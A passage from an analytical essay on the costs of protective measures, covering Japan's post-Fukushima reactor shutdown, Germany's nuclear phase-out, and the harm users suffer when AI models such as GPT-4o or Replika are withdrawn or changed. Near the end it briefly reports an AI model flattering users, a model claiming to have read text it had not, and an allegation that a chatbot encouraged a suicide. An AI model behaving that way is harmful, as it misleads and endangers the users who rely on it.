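Japan's 54 reactors supplied about 30% of its electricity. When the earthquake struck, 37 of them were running, and by May 2012 all were off. Two ran for about a year from that July, and then none ran until August 2015. Power companies restarted old coal, gas and oil plants and imported more fuel, which cost about an extra 3.1 trillion yen a year, or 0.65% of GDP.

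Each of Japan's ten electricity regions had a single power company, which needed the government's permission to raise household prices. The table shows how much prices rose between January 2011 and December 2014 in five of the regions.

| Region | Nuclear share of electricity, 2010 | Rise in household price | Main replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | 28% | 38% | gas |
| Hokkaido | 44% | 33% | coal and oil |
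| Kansai (Osaka) | 44% | 29% | gas and oil |
| Chugoku (Hiroshima) | 3% | 15% | little to replace |
| Okinawa | 0% | 14% | nothing to replace |

The companies got permission to raise prices at different times, so prices jumped in different months in different places. Neidell and his co-authors used these jumps to study 21 large cities, home to 28% of Japan's population, month by month from 2007 to 2014.

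For every 10% increase in price, households used an estimated 3% less electricity. The drop came only after two months, once the higher price had appeared on a bill. It was clear in winter, but the smaller drop in summer could have been due to chance.

The researchers found that each day below freezing raised the monthly death rate by about 0.67% compared with a mild day.

Finally, the study found that cold killed more people when electricity cost more. A 10% price increase made freezing weather roughly a third more deadly. The likely reason is that people heated their homes less, since most homes in the sample used electric air conditioners for heating as well as cooling.

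Electricity prices in the 21 cities rose by an average of 5.8% a year from 2011 to 2014. The researchers attribute 320 deaths a year to these increases, or 1,280 over the four years. About 310,000 people died in those cities each year, so the estimate amounts to roughly one death in a thousand, too few for local doctors or officials to notice. Scaled up to the whole country, the estimate is more than 4,500 deaths over the same four years.

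### How reliable is the estimate?

The earthquake is unlikely to explain the result. The researchers compared cities in the same month and allowed for differences between cities in each year. Leaving out the region the tsunami hit hardest barely changed the estimate.

The effects of the government's energy-saving campaigns are harder to separate from those of prices, because the regions that had depended most on nuclear power generally faced both large price increases and strict savings targets. The method removes any effect a campaign had on a city's death rate over a whole year, but not the effect of people heating their homes less on freezing days because the government had asked them to save power. Some deaths attributed to prices may therefore be due to the campaigns, though the shutdown would still have caused them.

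Oil prices are a more serious problem for the estimate, because the shutdown did not cause most of their rise. Oil cost more than $100 a barrel in 2012, and electricity prices rose 14% even in Okinawa, which had no reactors. If electricity prices everywhere would have risen 14% without the shutdown, then the shutdown caused only about 40% of the average increase in the 21 cities, and the estimated toll falls from 1,280 to about 500.

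But the study also counts each price increase only in the year it happened, although bills stayed high afterwards. Counting the accumulated increases would multiply the toll by about 2.5. The two corrections happen to cancel out, but the total depends heavily on how it is calculated.

Chance is also a large source of error. The study's best estimate is that higher prices reduced deaths in hours between 0 and 4°C, though it is too imprecise to rule out no effect. These hours were about five times as common as freezing ones, so including them would cancel out all 320 annual deaths. Leaving them out is reasonable, because expensive heating surely does not save lives at 3°C, but such an implausible estimate shows that the true toll could be far from 1,280. However, Neidell and colleagues cite an American study that supports the direction of the effect. It found that fewer people died in winter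 when cheaper natural gas lowered heating costs.

### Asking people to use less air conditioning

To avoid summer blackouts, the government asked regions to cut electricity use by as much as 15%. It advised households to set air conditioners no lower than 28°C and to use fans instead if they could. In *Energy Saving May Kill* (2023), the economists He and Tanaka compared regions with different savings targets and estimated that the campaigns led to about 7,710 early deaths a year. Most of the extra deaths occurred in hot weather, among people over 65.

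Researchers found that higher prices explained only 10 to 30% of the fall in electricity use. Most of the rest came from people voluntarily responding to requests and social pressure. In a 2011 survey of the Tokyo area, 71% of respondents said they had turned up the temperature on their air conditioners. Ambulance records also fit this explanation, since more people needed treatment for heatstroke on hot days in places with higher electricity-saving targets. Younger adults got heatstroke too, but most recovered.

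Neidell and colleagues found no extra deaths in hot weather, perhaps because they looked only at prices. Across Japan, electricity use fell by 8.5% in summer but less than 1% in winter, which helps explain the summer deaths. But the winter figure understates how much people cut back, because the winters after the accident were colder. The two studies' totals should not be added, because the campaigns and the price increases overlapped.

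### Germany replaced nuclear power with coal

Germany also turned against nuclear power after Fukushima, but its households did not have to use much less electricity. It had 17 reactors, which supplied about a quarter of its power. The government took eight older ones offline almost immediately and then closed them for good. It planned to close the others in stages by 2022, but the last three ran until April 2023.

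Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, used hourly data to predict how much each power plant would have produced between 2010 and 2017 with and without the nuclear closures. The closures removed an average of 53 terawatt-hours of nuclear power a year. Hard coal replaced more than half of this, and imports and gas replaced most of the rest. Wholesale prices rose by only 3.9%. Wholesale prices make up about a quarter of what homes and small businesses pay, so this would have added about 1% to their bills.

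In Germany, the harm came from air pollution instead. Using emissions data for each plant, Jarvis and colleagues estimated that the extra pollution killed more than 1,100 people a year. They put the total cost of the phase-out at $12 billion a year, including $8.7 billion for these deaths. A second method, based on air-quality monitors, gave only $4.3 billion for the deaths. That figure is probably too low because it covers only people living within 20 km of a power plant. The version published in 2022, *The private and external costs of Germany’s nuclear phase-out*, lowered the total to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year.

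After deciding on the phase-out, Germany raised its 2020 target for renewable electricity from 30% to 35%. The closures may therefore have led it to build more wind and solar farms, a benefit this comparison leaves out. If so, those farms replaced some coal power, and the closures did less harm than the estimates suggest.

*The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026), by the campaign group WePlanet, gives a higher figure of about 24,000 early deaths from the extra coal, or some 1,600 a year. The group supports nuclear power, but some increase over the earlier estimate is to be expected because Germany has closed seven more reactors since 2017.

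### The accident the shutdown might have prevented

In an earlier version of *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi concluded that stopping the reactors had contributed to more deaths than the accident. In a brief for the Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank, they wrote that the shutdown "caused more harm than good." They compared their estimate with 130 projected radiation deaths and 1,232 deaths from the evacuation, a total of 1,362. They estimated 1,280 deaths in the 21 cities, which is below that total, so their claim depends on scaling up to the whole country.

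The comparison is also the wrong one for judging the shutdown. Stopping the remaining reactors could prevent only another accident, not deaths from the one that had already happened. The averted harm is therefore the chance that another accident would have occurred during the shutdown if the reactors had kept running, multiplied by the damage it would have done. The later version of the paper acknowledges that a meltdown can be catastrophic and that the next one might cause more radiation deaths than Fukushima is expected to, but it does not estimate the averted harm.

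The threshold formula gives a rough idea of how large the risk of another accident would have to be to justify the shutdown. Four years of replacement power cost about 12 trillion yen. Adding 4,500 deaths, at the illustrative $10 million each used earlier for the ash closures, brings C to about 17 trillion yen. Jarvis and colleagues cite an estimate that the Fukushima accident will cost between 35 and 80 trillion yen over forty years. If another accident would do the same damage and the shutdown would certainly prevent it, the threshold is between 21 and 49%. Using He and Tanaka's estimate of deaths instead of the 4,500 raises the threshold above 50%, even at the highest accident cost.

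Japan had run commercial reactors for about 45 years with one accident on this scale, which suggests a 9% chance of another over four years. At that rate, the shutdown did more harm than it was likely to prevent.

There are good reasons to think the risk in 2011 was higher than the record suggests. The accident had just shown that a Japanese plant's defences against tsunamis and power cuts were inadequate, and other plants might have had the same faults. Much of the radioactive release blew out to sea, and an accident upwind of Tokyo could have been far more expensive. An accident that did twice the damage would halve the threshold. But stopping a reactor does not remove all the danger, because its fuel still needs cooling.

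These arguments support a short shutdown better than a long one. Inspectors needed time to find out which plants were vulnerable, and Japan replaced its nuclear regulator in 2012 and introduced new safety standards in July 2013. The arguments are also stronger for some plants than others. According to He and Tanaka, the government first stopped reactors in areas with a high risk of earthquakes and only later suspended those in safer areas. A graduated response could have kept some of the safer reactors running while inspectors checked them, although many local people would have objected.

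The case for Germany's closures is weaker. The American Council on Science and Health's *Nuclear Power*, which summarises the German study, cites published estimates that put the cost of accident risk and waste storage for the lost nuclear power at about $200 million a year. At $30 per megawatt-hour, far above those estimates, the cost would be about $2 billion a year. It would have to be about €56 per megawatt-hour to match even the lowest estimate of the harm from the closures, €3 billion a year. Still, 81% of Germans supported the phase-out in a 2015 survey, perhaps because a nuclear accident is easier to picture than 1,100 deaths from air pollution.

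### Dependence, substitutes and notice

The harm from withdrawing a service can be written as a simple formula. If N people depend on it, a share s of them switch to a substitute and the rest go without, then

R = N × [(1 − s) × g + s × d]

where g is the average harm from going without and d is the average extra harm from the substitute, including harm to other people.

The harm from removing a service depends on who relies on it as well as how many people do. Almost all the extra deaths that He and Tanaka found were among older people, although younger adults also used less air conditioning. The average user's loss is therefore a poor guide to the danger for the most vulnerable, and R can be large even when N is small, if g is high. The same would be true of withdrawing an AI model that a few hospitals rely on.

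The quality of the substitute matters as much as whether there is one. The islands of Hokkaido and Shikoku had both relied on nuclear power for more than 40% of their electricity. Shikoku replaced it mostly with coal, while Hokkaido used as much oil as coal. Oil was more expensive, so prices rose more in Hokkaido. But coal would have been a poor choice for protecting everyone's health, because it can pollute the air for people living near the power plants. In Germany, air pollution accounted for the larger part of the harm.

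Advance notice helps only if people use the time to find a substitute or make a poor one safer. Germany gave years of notice for its later reactor closures, yet fossil-fuel plants were still filling much of the gap in 2017. Japan had very little notice before the summer of 2011, too little to build new power stations, but the government could still have warned doctors and carers that frail people should keep their air conditioners on.

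Japan had more time to prepare for the price increases, because it took power companies about two years to get the regulated part of their prices changed. National and local governments already paid energy allowances to poor households and could have raised them before each increase. They kept the allowances fixed even as electricity prices rose by as much as 38%.

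## Why authorities overreact, and when they do the opposite

Most Germans supported closing their country's reactors, although the closures probably did more harm than good. Public fear and officials' fear of blame both push governments towards drastic measures. Either fear can also have the opposite effect, so that a warning comes too late or not at all.

### Dread risk and the neglect of probability

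According to *Perception of risk* (Slovic, 1987), people judge hazards on two scales, dread and unfamiliarity. Dread is high when a danger seems uncontrollable, catastrophic and forced on people. Unfamiliarity is high when a danger is new, invisible or slow to show its effects. In surveys covering 30 hazards, the more people dreaded a hazard and the deadlier they thought an accident would be, the riskier they judged it. They rated nuclear power at or near the worst end of every scale. X-rays also expose people to radiation, but respondents found them more familiar and less frightening.

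A dread risk is one that people fear more than its expected toll warrants, because it seems uncontrollable, catastrophic or unfamiliar. *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire* (Gigerenzer, 2006) contrasts such risks with medical errors, which by one estimate killed 44,000 to 98,000 people a year in American hospitals. These deaths happen one at a time, and few people avoid hospitals because of them.

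Sunstein (2002) argues in *Probability Neglect* that when people feel strong emotion, they think about how bad an outcome would be and hardly consider how likely it is. In one experiment he describes, people said how much they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20 or a chance of receiving a painful but harmless electric shock.

| Outcome to avoid | Median payment at a 1% chance | Median payment at a 99% chance |
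|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

The shock was 99 times as likely in the second case, but people would pay less than half as much again to avoid it.

Sunstein's own experiment gave a weaker result. He asked 83 law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. When the risk was ten times as high, students who read a plain description offered 173% more on average, and those who read a gruesome one offered 81% more, though this difference could be due to chance. Even with the plain description, offers rose far less than tenfold, so people seem to handle small probabilities badly when they are calm, too. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2011), in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, report that people offered the same amount to remove a vividly described risk of cancer from arsenic even when the risk was ten times as high. These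 offers were all hypothetical, and Sunstein expects people to give more weight to probability when they can see what they give up by being cautious.

Someone who neglects probability drops p from the action threshold, p × e × H > C. A mayor who does this compares the 897 people the evacuation could save with the 20 it would kill, and evacuates at every alarm. If the chance of a burst is only one in a thousand, the evacuation saves 0.9 lives on average and kills 20 people.

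Some scholars defend the public's judgement because ordinary people care about things that a count of deaths leaves out, such as whether a risk is voluntary and who bears it. Sunstein accepts that this is partly true. Such values can justify giving a radiation death more weight than a road death, but they can't explain why someone would pay almost as much to avoid a 1% chance of a shock as a 99% chance. In another experiment he cites, people saw a much greater threat in nuclear waste than in radon, a natural radioactive gas, when the stated risk was the same. The difference in outrage had about as much effect as a 4,000-fold difference in risk.

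Voters who have just seen a disaster ask their government to act, even if another is unlikely. Sunstein thinks agencies can neglect probability as voters do, and that politicians exploit the habit. He adds that fear is itself a harm. If people will stay afraid whatever officials tell them, a measure that calms them has a real benefit, which should be weighed against its costs.

### Driving instead of flying after September 2001

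After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Americans flew less. Airline passenger-miles were 20% lower in October than a year earlier, 17% lower in November and 12% lower in December. Gigerenzer suspected that many people had driven instead and that some had died in crashes. In *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents*, he estimated 353 extra road deaths in the last three months of 2001.

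His 2006 paper averaged the number of fatal crashes in each month from 1996 to 2000, then added nine a month because 2001 had been running slightly above that average before the attacks. From October 2001 to September 2002 there were 1,505 more fatal crashes than this baseline. At 1.06 deaths per fatal crash, that is 1,595 deaths, about six times the 256 deaths on the hijacked planes. Traffic on rural interstate highways, where people make long trips, had been growing by about 1% a year but grew by 5.2% in the three months after the attacks. The extra traffic and the extra crashes both disappeared after about a year.

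The comparison with the 256 does not show that the drivers chose badly, because they were trying to avoid the next hijacking. A better test is to compare the risks of driving and flying. By Gigerenzer's figure, driving 12 miles carries about the same risk of death as a nonstop flight, so driving 1,000 miles was safer only if terrorism had made flying more than about 80 times as dangerous as usual. Nobody could rule that out in the first days, but it became less plausible with each month that passed without another hijacking.

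Other researchers have disputed that people switched to driving at all. In *Driving under the influence (of stress)* (2009), Su and colleagues found no significant national rise in miles driven or in road deaths in the last three months of 2001. Americans had driven about 2.9% more each year since 1970, the same increase Gigerenzer had reported for those months. Road deaths and fatal accidents involving alcohol or drugs rose significantly only in the Northeast, and Su and colleagues suggest that people living near the attacks drove worse because they were under stress. There is some evidence of a similar effect in Israel, where Stecklov and Goldstein's *Terror attacks influence driving behavior in Israel* (2004) found that fatal accidents rose by 35% three days after an attack.

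*Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents* (Ayton, Murray and Hampton, 2019) describes a 2012 reply by Gigerenzer and Wolfgang Gaissmaier, who compared all 50 states and Washington, D.C. They found that monthly driving rose by 27 miles per inhabitant after the attacks, compared with about 10 miles in the same months of earlier years. It rose most in states with many highways and cars per person. Traffic deaths rose where driving rose, with no clear link to distance from New York. This is better evidence than the national test by Su and colleagues, which compared only nine monthly figures and could easily have missed a moderate rise.

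The number of extra road deaths is still uncertain. Gigerenzer first counted 353 over three months, but Sivak and Flannagan (2004), in *Consequences for road traffic fatalities of the reduction in flying*, estimated 1,018 for the same months. Most of these were on local roads, and pedestrians and cyclists made up a disproportionate share, which does not fit the idea that people were simply driving instead of flying. Estimates for the whole period run as high as 2,300. Road deaths probably did rise, but fear of flying may explain only part of the increase.

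Airport security may explain another part, because it made flying slower. The Cornell Daily Sun (2005) quotes Daniel Simon, co-author of a separate study of the deaths, as saying the researchers "cannot distinguish at all" between fear and the hassle of security. *Excess Automobile Deaths as a Result of 9/11* (Schneier, 2013) quotes an essay citing an estimate that security delays cause 500 or more extra road deaths a year, because people drive short distances instead of flying. If that is right, the government's security measures were killing people in the same way as the public's fear, and would continue to do so after the fear faded.

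People who avoid a feared hazard do not always switch to a more dangerous alternative. In March 2004, bombs on four Madrid commuter trains killed about 190 people, and Spaniards took fewer trains for two months. But according to Gigerenzer, road traffic and fatal accidents also fell. *Avoiding the Death Risk of Avoiding a Dread Risk* suggests that this was because Spain had experienced terrorist attacks for decades and its people relied less on cars than Americans did.

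After the London bombings of July 2005, passengers made 7.1% fewer underground journeys than expected over the following nine months, and the number of cyclists on main roads was 10.6% higher than expected. Ayton and his colleagues estimate that 214 more cyclists than expected were hurt or killed in the second half of the year, an increase of 15.4%. Car casualties did not rise, perhaps because few people drive to work in central London. Cycling there caused about 16 times as many deaths per trip as the underground. As with the loss of nuclear power, the harm depended on what people used instead.

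### What the official stands to lose

An official deciding on a protective measure also has her own career to consider. The table shows what could happen to the mayor of the dam town. It uses the death figures from earlier and an invented blame scale on which 100 ends her career.

| The mayor | The dam | Deaths | Blame on the mayor |
|---|---|---|---|
| evacuates | bursts | 23 | 0 |
| evacuates | holds | 20 | 1 |
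| does nothing | bursts | 900 | 100 |
| does nothing | holds | 0 | 0 |

She gets only one point of blame for a needless evacuation, because the 20 deaths are scattered across roads and shelters and few people connect them with her order.

Counting deaths, the evacuation is worthwhile above a probability of 2.2%. Counting blame, evacuating costs her (1 − p) × 1 on average and doing nothing costs her p × 100. These are equal when p is 1/101, or about 1%. In general, if M is the blame for a missed disaster and N the blame for a needless measure, the official's own threshold is

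p = N / (N + M)

When the probability is between 1% and 2.2%, the mayor protects her career by ordering an evacuation that kills more people than it saves. At 1.5%, the evacuation saves about 13 lives on average and kills 20 people. If she cares about lives as well as her career, her threshold for evacuating will be between 1% and 2.2%. Blame asymmetry is the difference between the punishment for acting needlessly and the punishment for failing to act.

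But the asymmetry can reverse. Suppose all 20 people die in one bus crash on the evacuation route, so that a needless evacuation brings her 20 points of blame instead of one. Her threshold becomes 20/120, or about 17%. If the chance of a burst is 10%, she will now keep everyone at home, although evacuating would on average save far more lives than it would take.

Surveys suggest that people in organisations often decide with their own protection in mind. Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018), in *C. Y. A*, call a decision defensive when managers protect themselves by choosing an option other than the one they think is best for the organisation. They surveyed 950 managers in a public administration, who said that on average 2.5 of their ten most important decisions in the past year had been defensive. That may be an underestimate, since managers had to admit to something unflattering. In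 a survey of 824 American doctors, 93% reported practising defensive medicine, such as ordering unnecessary tests. Neither survey covers emergencies, and the first does not show whether managers protected themselves by doing too much or too little.

Blame also depends on the organisation. In *Coping with uncertainty*, Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues (2025) gave 315 managers in a large organisation invented scenarios. The managers chose defensively more often when they had neither psychological safety (confidence that they could speak up or make a mistake without punishment) nor an authentic leader. Having either one was enough to make up for lacking the other. The researchers estimated that defensive decisions cost the organisation 10.8% of its annual revenue, though they call this a first estimate.

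Officials can also avoid blame by controlling the public account of events, passing decisions to someone else or following fixed rules, as the political scientist Christopher Hood describes in *The Blame Game*. The zero limit for volcanic ash left officials no choice but to close airspace, so nobody could blame them for doing so. The official inquiry into the foot-and-mouth epidemic could not find out who had decided to extend the cull.

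### When authorities do too little

Fear of blame can produce inaction as easily as action. Battini and Decarolis, in *Defensive Administration*, describe officials who do nothing, or choose a worse option, because they fear that a useful decision will hurt them personally. Much of administrative law exists to stop officials from abusing their powers, so signing an order gives a court something to examine, while waiting often does not.

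Neglecting probability also leads the public to underreact, because many people treat a risk below a certain level as zero. Sunstein cites a study in which 90% of people said they would not wear a seat belt after hearing that the chance of dying in an accident was 0.00000025 per trip. That adds up to 1% for someone who makes two trips a day for 55 years. More people buy earthquake insurance just after an earthquake, and fewer do as memories fade. In *Worst-Case Scenarios*, Sunstein suggests using this effect to get people to take precautions, by reminding them of real disasters.

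Voters give governments little reason to prepare. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in 2009 that American voters reward a president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on prevention. Families notice a relief cheque, but nobody can tell which houses would have flooded without prevention. The blame table omits this effect because it starts when the alarm comes. By then, the lack of earlier spending may have increased both the danger and the harm caused by responding to it, as it did for Fukushima's hospitals.

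Past false alarms give officials another reason to withhold a warning. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. This is probably because fewer people took shelter, though casualty figures don't record how people responded to the warnings. The threshold formula includes this harm from false alarms as F, which raised the dam town's threshold by only one percentage point. An official who withholds a warning at a 10% chance of disaster for fear of a false alarm is giving that harm far too much weight.

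In the Valencia floods of 29 October 2024, Spain's weather agency issued its highest warning in the morning. The regional government did not send an emergency alert to people's phones until the evening, when water had already swept through several towns. It is not clear that fear of a false alarm caused the delay. But an alert telling people to stay away from rivers, underpasses and basement garages would have caused little disruption, so even a modest chance of flooding justified sending it hours earlier.

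The same authority can underreact and then overreact in a single emergency. A disaster makes the danger easy to picture, but by then it is too late to prevent the disaster. British ministers were slow to admit that foot-and-mouth was out of control, then ordered the cull of neighbouring herds when infections had probably already peaked. Japan had left its reactors poorly protected against tsunamis, then kept almost all of them off for years.

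### What pushes a decision each way

Whether an authority does too much or too little depends partly on which harm people can see. Television crews can film a flood or a reactor explosion, but the harm from the response may be an old man turning down his heating, which nobody films. When that harm is spread out or delayed, officials have little reason to limit the response. When the response would close shops and factories today and the hazard is still only a forecast, the harm from the response is easier to see, and officials tend to wait.

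Who pays for a protective measure can also affect how authorities act. The authorities that closed European airspace in 2010 left the losses to airlines and passengers, so a long closure cost them little directly. But the airlines were few, organised and losing money fast, and they attacked the closure. Japanese households with higher electricity bills had no comparable lobby. A government that orders a company to suspend an AI model, as happened with two Claude models in June 2026, also leaves most of the loss to the company and its customers.

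People who stand to lose from a measure can cut short a harmful one, but they can also delay a useful one, as opponents of vaccinating Cumbria's cattle did in 2001. An authority that has to pay for a measure from its own budget has a similar reason to delay it.

An official whom the public will blame for a missed disaster has reason to act early and broadly. If she will be held personally responsible for the losses her order causes, she has reason to wait. When several bodies share responsibility, each can leave the decision to another. After the Valencia floods, the regional and national authorities blamed each other for the late alert. Making one person responsible solves that problem, but she will lean towards overreaction unless someone also tracks the harm her orders cause.

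## What users lose when an AI model is withdrawn or changed

People who use an AI model every day can lose a lot when its developer withdraws it. Their work may stop because they had planned to do it with the model. They may no longer be able to do a task unaided, or a process they built around the model may not run on any other. Those who talked to it as a friend may grieve. Losing it may endanger the health of a blind person who uses it to read medicine labels. A developer can also cause these losses by changing how a model behaves while keeping its name.

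Angry posts suggest that such losses happen, but don't show how many users suffer them or how badly. Measuring the harm requires comparing people who lost the model with similar people who kept it, or with themselves before they lost it. Researchers have made reasonable comparisons for some kinds of work and weaker ones for emotional harm, but few if any for disabled people and patients.

### Work that stops

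Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, on 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns and lifted the ban in late April. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared more than 8,000 software developers in Italy, Austria and France who used GitHub, a code-sharing website. Among Italian developers who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of releasing a new version of a program on a given day halved in the first two working days of the ban, then returned to normal. Broader measures of output did not clearly change.

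Italians also looked for ways around the block. Google searches for VPNs, which hide a user's location, jumped on the first working day. Use of the less detectable entry points to Tor, a network for anonymous browsing, was about 9% higher over the week. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggested that developers lost time setting up these tools.

Releases are rare, so by the paper's averages the halving amounts to about 23 fewer occasions on which an Italian developer released something. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), a longer version that superseded the first, covered more than 36,000 users over four working days and found no significant change in overall output. Italian developers resolved about a third fewer issues (reported bugs and requests), but those with newer accounts were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two days.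 ChatGPT may have been slowing these newer users down. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite a test in which 52% of its answers to programming questions were wrong and readers missed the errors 39% of the time.

Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) disagree in *Beyond Code*. They followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal for four months and found that losing ChatGPT reduced productivity by 6.4% and the use of new programming languages by 8.4%. Inexperienced developers lost the most productivity. Bonabi and colleagues argue that a four-day study is too short to show the effect, because people write software in cycles of design, coding and testing. This could explain why the shorter study found no overall loss, but not why it found that beginners did better without ChatGPT.

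The ban probably reduced open-source developers' output by a few per cent at most. Many had a substitute because GitHub's AI coding tool still worked in Italy, and those who wanted ChatGPT could reach it through a VPN. Using VPNs also reduced whatever protection the ban gave Italians' privacy.

People rely on AI far more now than in 2023, so recent outages are a better guide to what a withdrawal would do today. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled a registry of 5,868 incidents since January 2025 at 30 providers of AI and related services. Wu then studied people who run automated trading programs on Ethereum, a public blockchain that records when each program is released and when it trades. The table shows how many of them released a new program after an eight-hour disruption to AI services for developers, compared with a normal day.

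| Day | Traders releasing a new program (normal = 1) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Day of the disruption | 0.67 | 0.49–0.92 |
| One day later | 0.82 | 0.57–1.17 |
| Two days later | 0.66 | 0.51–0.86 |
| Three days later | 1.23 | 0.90–1.69 |

Over the four days the traders released about 15% fewer programs, or roughly 0.6 of a normal day's releases. The true loss could be anywhere from almost nothing to 1.2 days' releases. Their other blockchain contracts did not become less frequent, so a general fault is unlikely to be the cause. But the blockchain does not show who was using AI, and these traders are a small, specialised group.

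Trading programs that were already running kept working because they do not use an AI model while they trade. A model takes seconds to reply, and the programs decide trades in milliseconds. A customer-service or medical system that needs the model for every answer would stop at once. A developer planning a withdrawal needs to know which customers use the model only to build their systems and which need it to run them.

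In *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) also use outages to study investors, and conclude that a significant number use ChatGPT in ways that influence their trades. That is evidence of dependence but not necessarily of harm, since an investor who trades less during an outage may be no worse off.

### Skills and processes that depend on the model

An outage of a few hours shows little about whether people can still do the work themselves. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten heavy users in South Korea to go without chatbots and similar tools for four working days. The users kept diaries, and the researchers interviewed them afterwards.

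Participants put tasks off or abandoned them, and some accepted lower-quality work. One, an English teacher, changed her schedule or worked overtime because finding materials took so much longer. All ten said relying on AI had held back their skills. A junior developer called himself "a developer who can't even catch a bug". But they also understood their work better when they did it themselves and felt it was more their own, and some found asking a colleague more useful than asking a chatbot.

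The participants reported losing skills, but the researchers did not test for this. Most participants were students, and the researchers had chosen people who scored high on a scale of dependence. The participants also knew they would get the tools back after four days, so it made sense to postpone work.

However, Wu cites research on customer-support agents who, after using an AI assistant for several months, kept their faster pace when it went down. Perhaps the agents had learned good answers by seeing them repeatedly, whereas a programmer who pastes in code without reading it learns little. If so, the harm from a withdrawal depends on both how and how much people used the model.

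A process can be harder to recover than a skill because it may work with only one model. Some users spent months learning how to phrase requests to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT for much of 2024 and 2025. OpenAI offers developers fixed copies of its models, but it also offered a version called chatgpt-4o-latest, which it removed on 17 February 2026. According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), the most recent fixed copy of GPT-4o dates from November 2024, and there is no fixed copy of chatgpt-4o-latest. Anyone whose process depended on that version has to rebuild the process.

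### Replika's change of personality

In February 2023, two months before it blocked ChatGPT, the Italian data protection authority ordered the American company behind Replika, an AI companion app, to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content. The company strengthened its age checks and removed erotic role play for users worldwide. Companions that had flirted with their users the week before now replied "let's change the subject".

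About half of Replika's users considered their relationship with their companion romantic. Many wrote on Reddit that they felt rejected or heartbroken, and moderators posted links to suicide-prevention hotlines. On 24 March the company let people who had joined before 1 February go back to the old version.

In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) surveyed 101 Replika users recruited on Reddit, who felt closer to their AI companion than to their best human friend. Active users also expected to mourn its loss more than the loss of any other technology. The researchers compared posts in the Replika community before and after the update, and found that it had triggered mourning and signs of worse mental health. They also ran experiments to test whether offering to restore the old companion would reduce the harm.

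The timing is good evidence that the change caused the outcry. The outcry is weaker evidence about the mental health of typical users, because people in distress are more likely to post and their posts can't establish a diagnosis. People who volunteer for a survey in a Replika forum are also likely to be unusually attached to the chatbot, and the researchers do not claim that their samples represent the general population.

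Even so, Replika's response was much broader than the problem. The authority was concerned about minors, and its order applied to Italy, but the company removed the feature for adults everywhere. Age checks alone would have been narrower, though minors can often get past them. The later compromise was better designed because it gave existing users their companions back and kept new users from becoming attached to a feature that the company might remove again.

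*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) describes research on the closure of another companion app, Soulmate. Some users tried to recreate their companion on a different service, while others grieved as if for a death. Someone who regards a companion as a person may not accept a substitute, even one that can answer the same questions.

### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

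On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made a new model, GPT-5, the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Users complained within hours, many under the hashtag #keep4o. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026).

Lai collected all 1,482 English-language posts with that hashtag on X from 6 to 14 August, which came from only 381 accounts. Two people read and coded every post. About 13% described depending on GPT-4o for work, and 27% described an emotional bond with it, including some that described both. About two-thirds described neither. Lai also looked for talk of users' rights in posts that complained of being forced to switch, and concludes that the loss of choice helped turn private grievances into a collective protest.

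The study is a careful account of why people protested, but the 27% is a share of posts under a protest hashtag, so it cannot be applied to ChatGPT's users as a whole. Lai warns that people may exaggerate their feelings for an audience. The posts also do not show whether the people who wrote them lost income or became ill.

Some protesters said that GPT-5 performed worse, as well as being colder. In *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about new models, one user complained that GPT-5 had pretended to have read a story when it clearly hadn't. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested the claim that GPT-4o's successors were less caring and concluded that empathy was not what had changed. Users may still have lost something they valued, such as a familiar tone, which a test of empathy could miss.

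OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January 2026 that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had brought the model back because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred its style of conversation. By then only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o each day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

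If 100 million people use ChatGPT in a day, that 0.1% is still 100,000 people, and they are probably the ones who would miss the model most. The figure also leaves out people without a subscription, who could not choose GPT-4o. But by February subscribers had been able to try the newer models alongside the old one for six months, so anyone who only needed to move work to a newer model had a much better chance to do it than in August.

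### When the model itself is doing harm

Keeping a model that people are attached to can also hurt them. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old boy in California sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged his suicide, and other families have brought similar cases. Like the posts about Replika, these allegations do not by themselves show that the chatbot caused the harm, because a person may turn to a chatbot when already in crisis. OpenAI has listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o.

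The people at risk from such a model may also be the ones most hurt by its removal, much as the frailest nursing-home residents were in danger whether they left or stayed. In the threshold formula, both H and C are high for them, but no study has measured either. A developer could learn more by retiring a model for some users a few weeks before others, in random order, and comparing how often each group sends messages that suggest a crisis. But if there is already good evidence that the model is dangerous, leaving half the users on it for the experiment would be hard to defend.

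A faulty model is easier to withdraw soon after its release. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users and agree with them too readily. Within days it withdrew the update and restored the previous version. Almost everyone could return to a version they already knew, and few people had had time to build anything around the flattering one, so the withdrawal did very little harm, much less than it would have done a year later.

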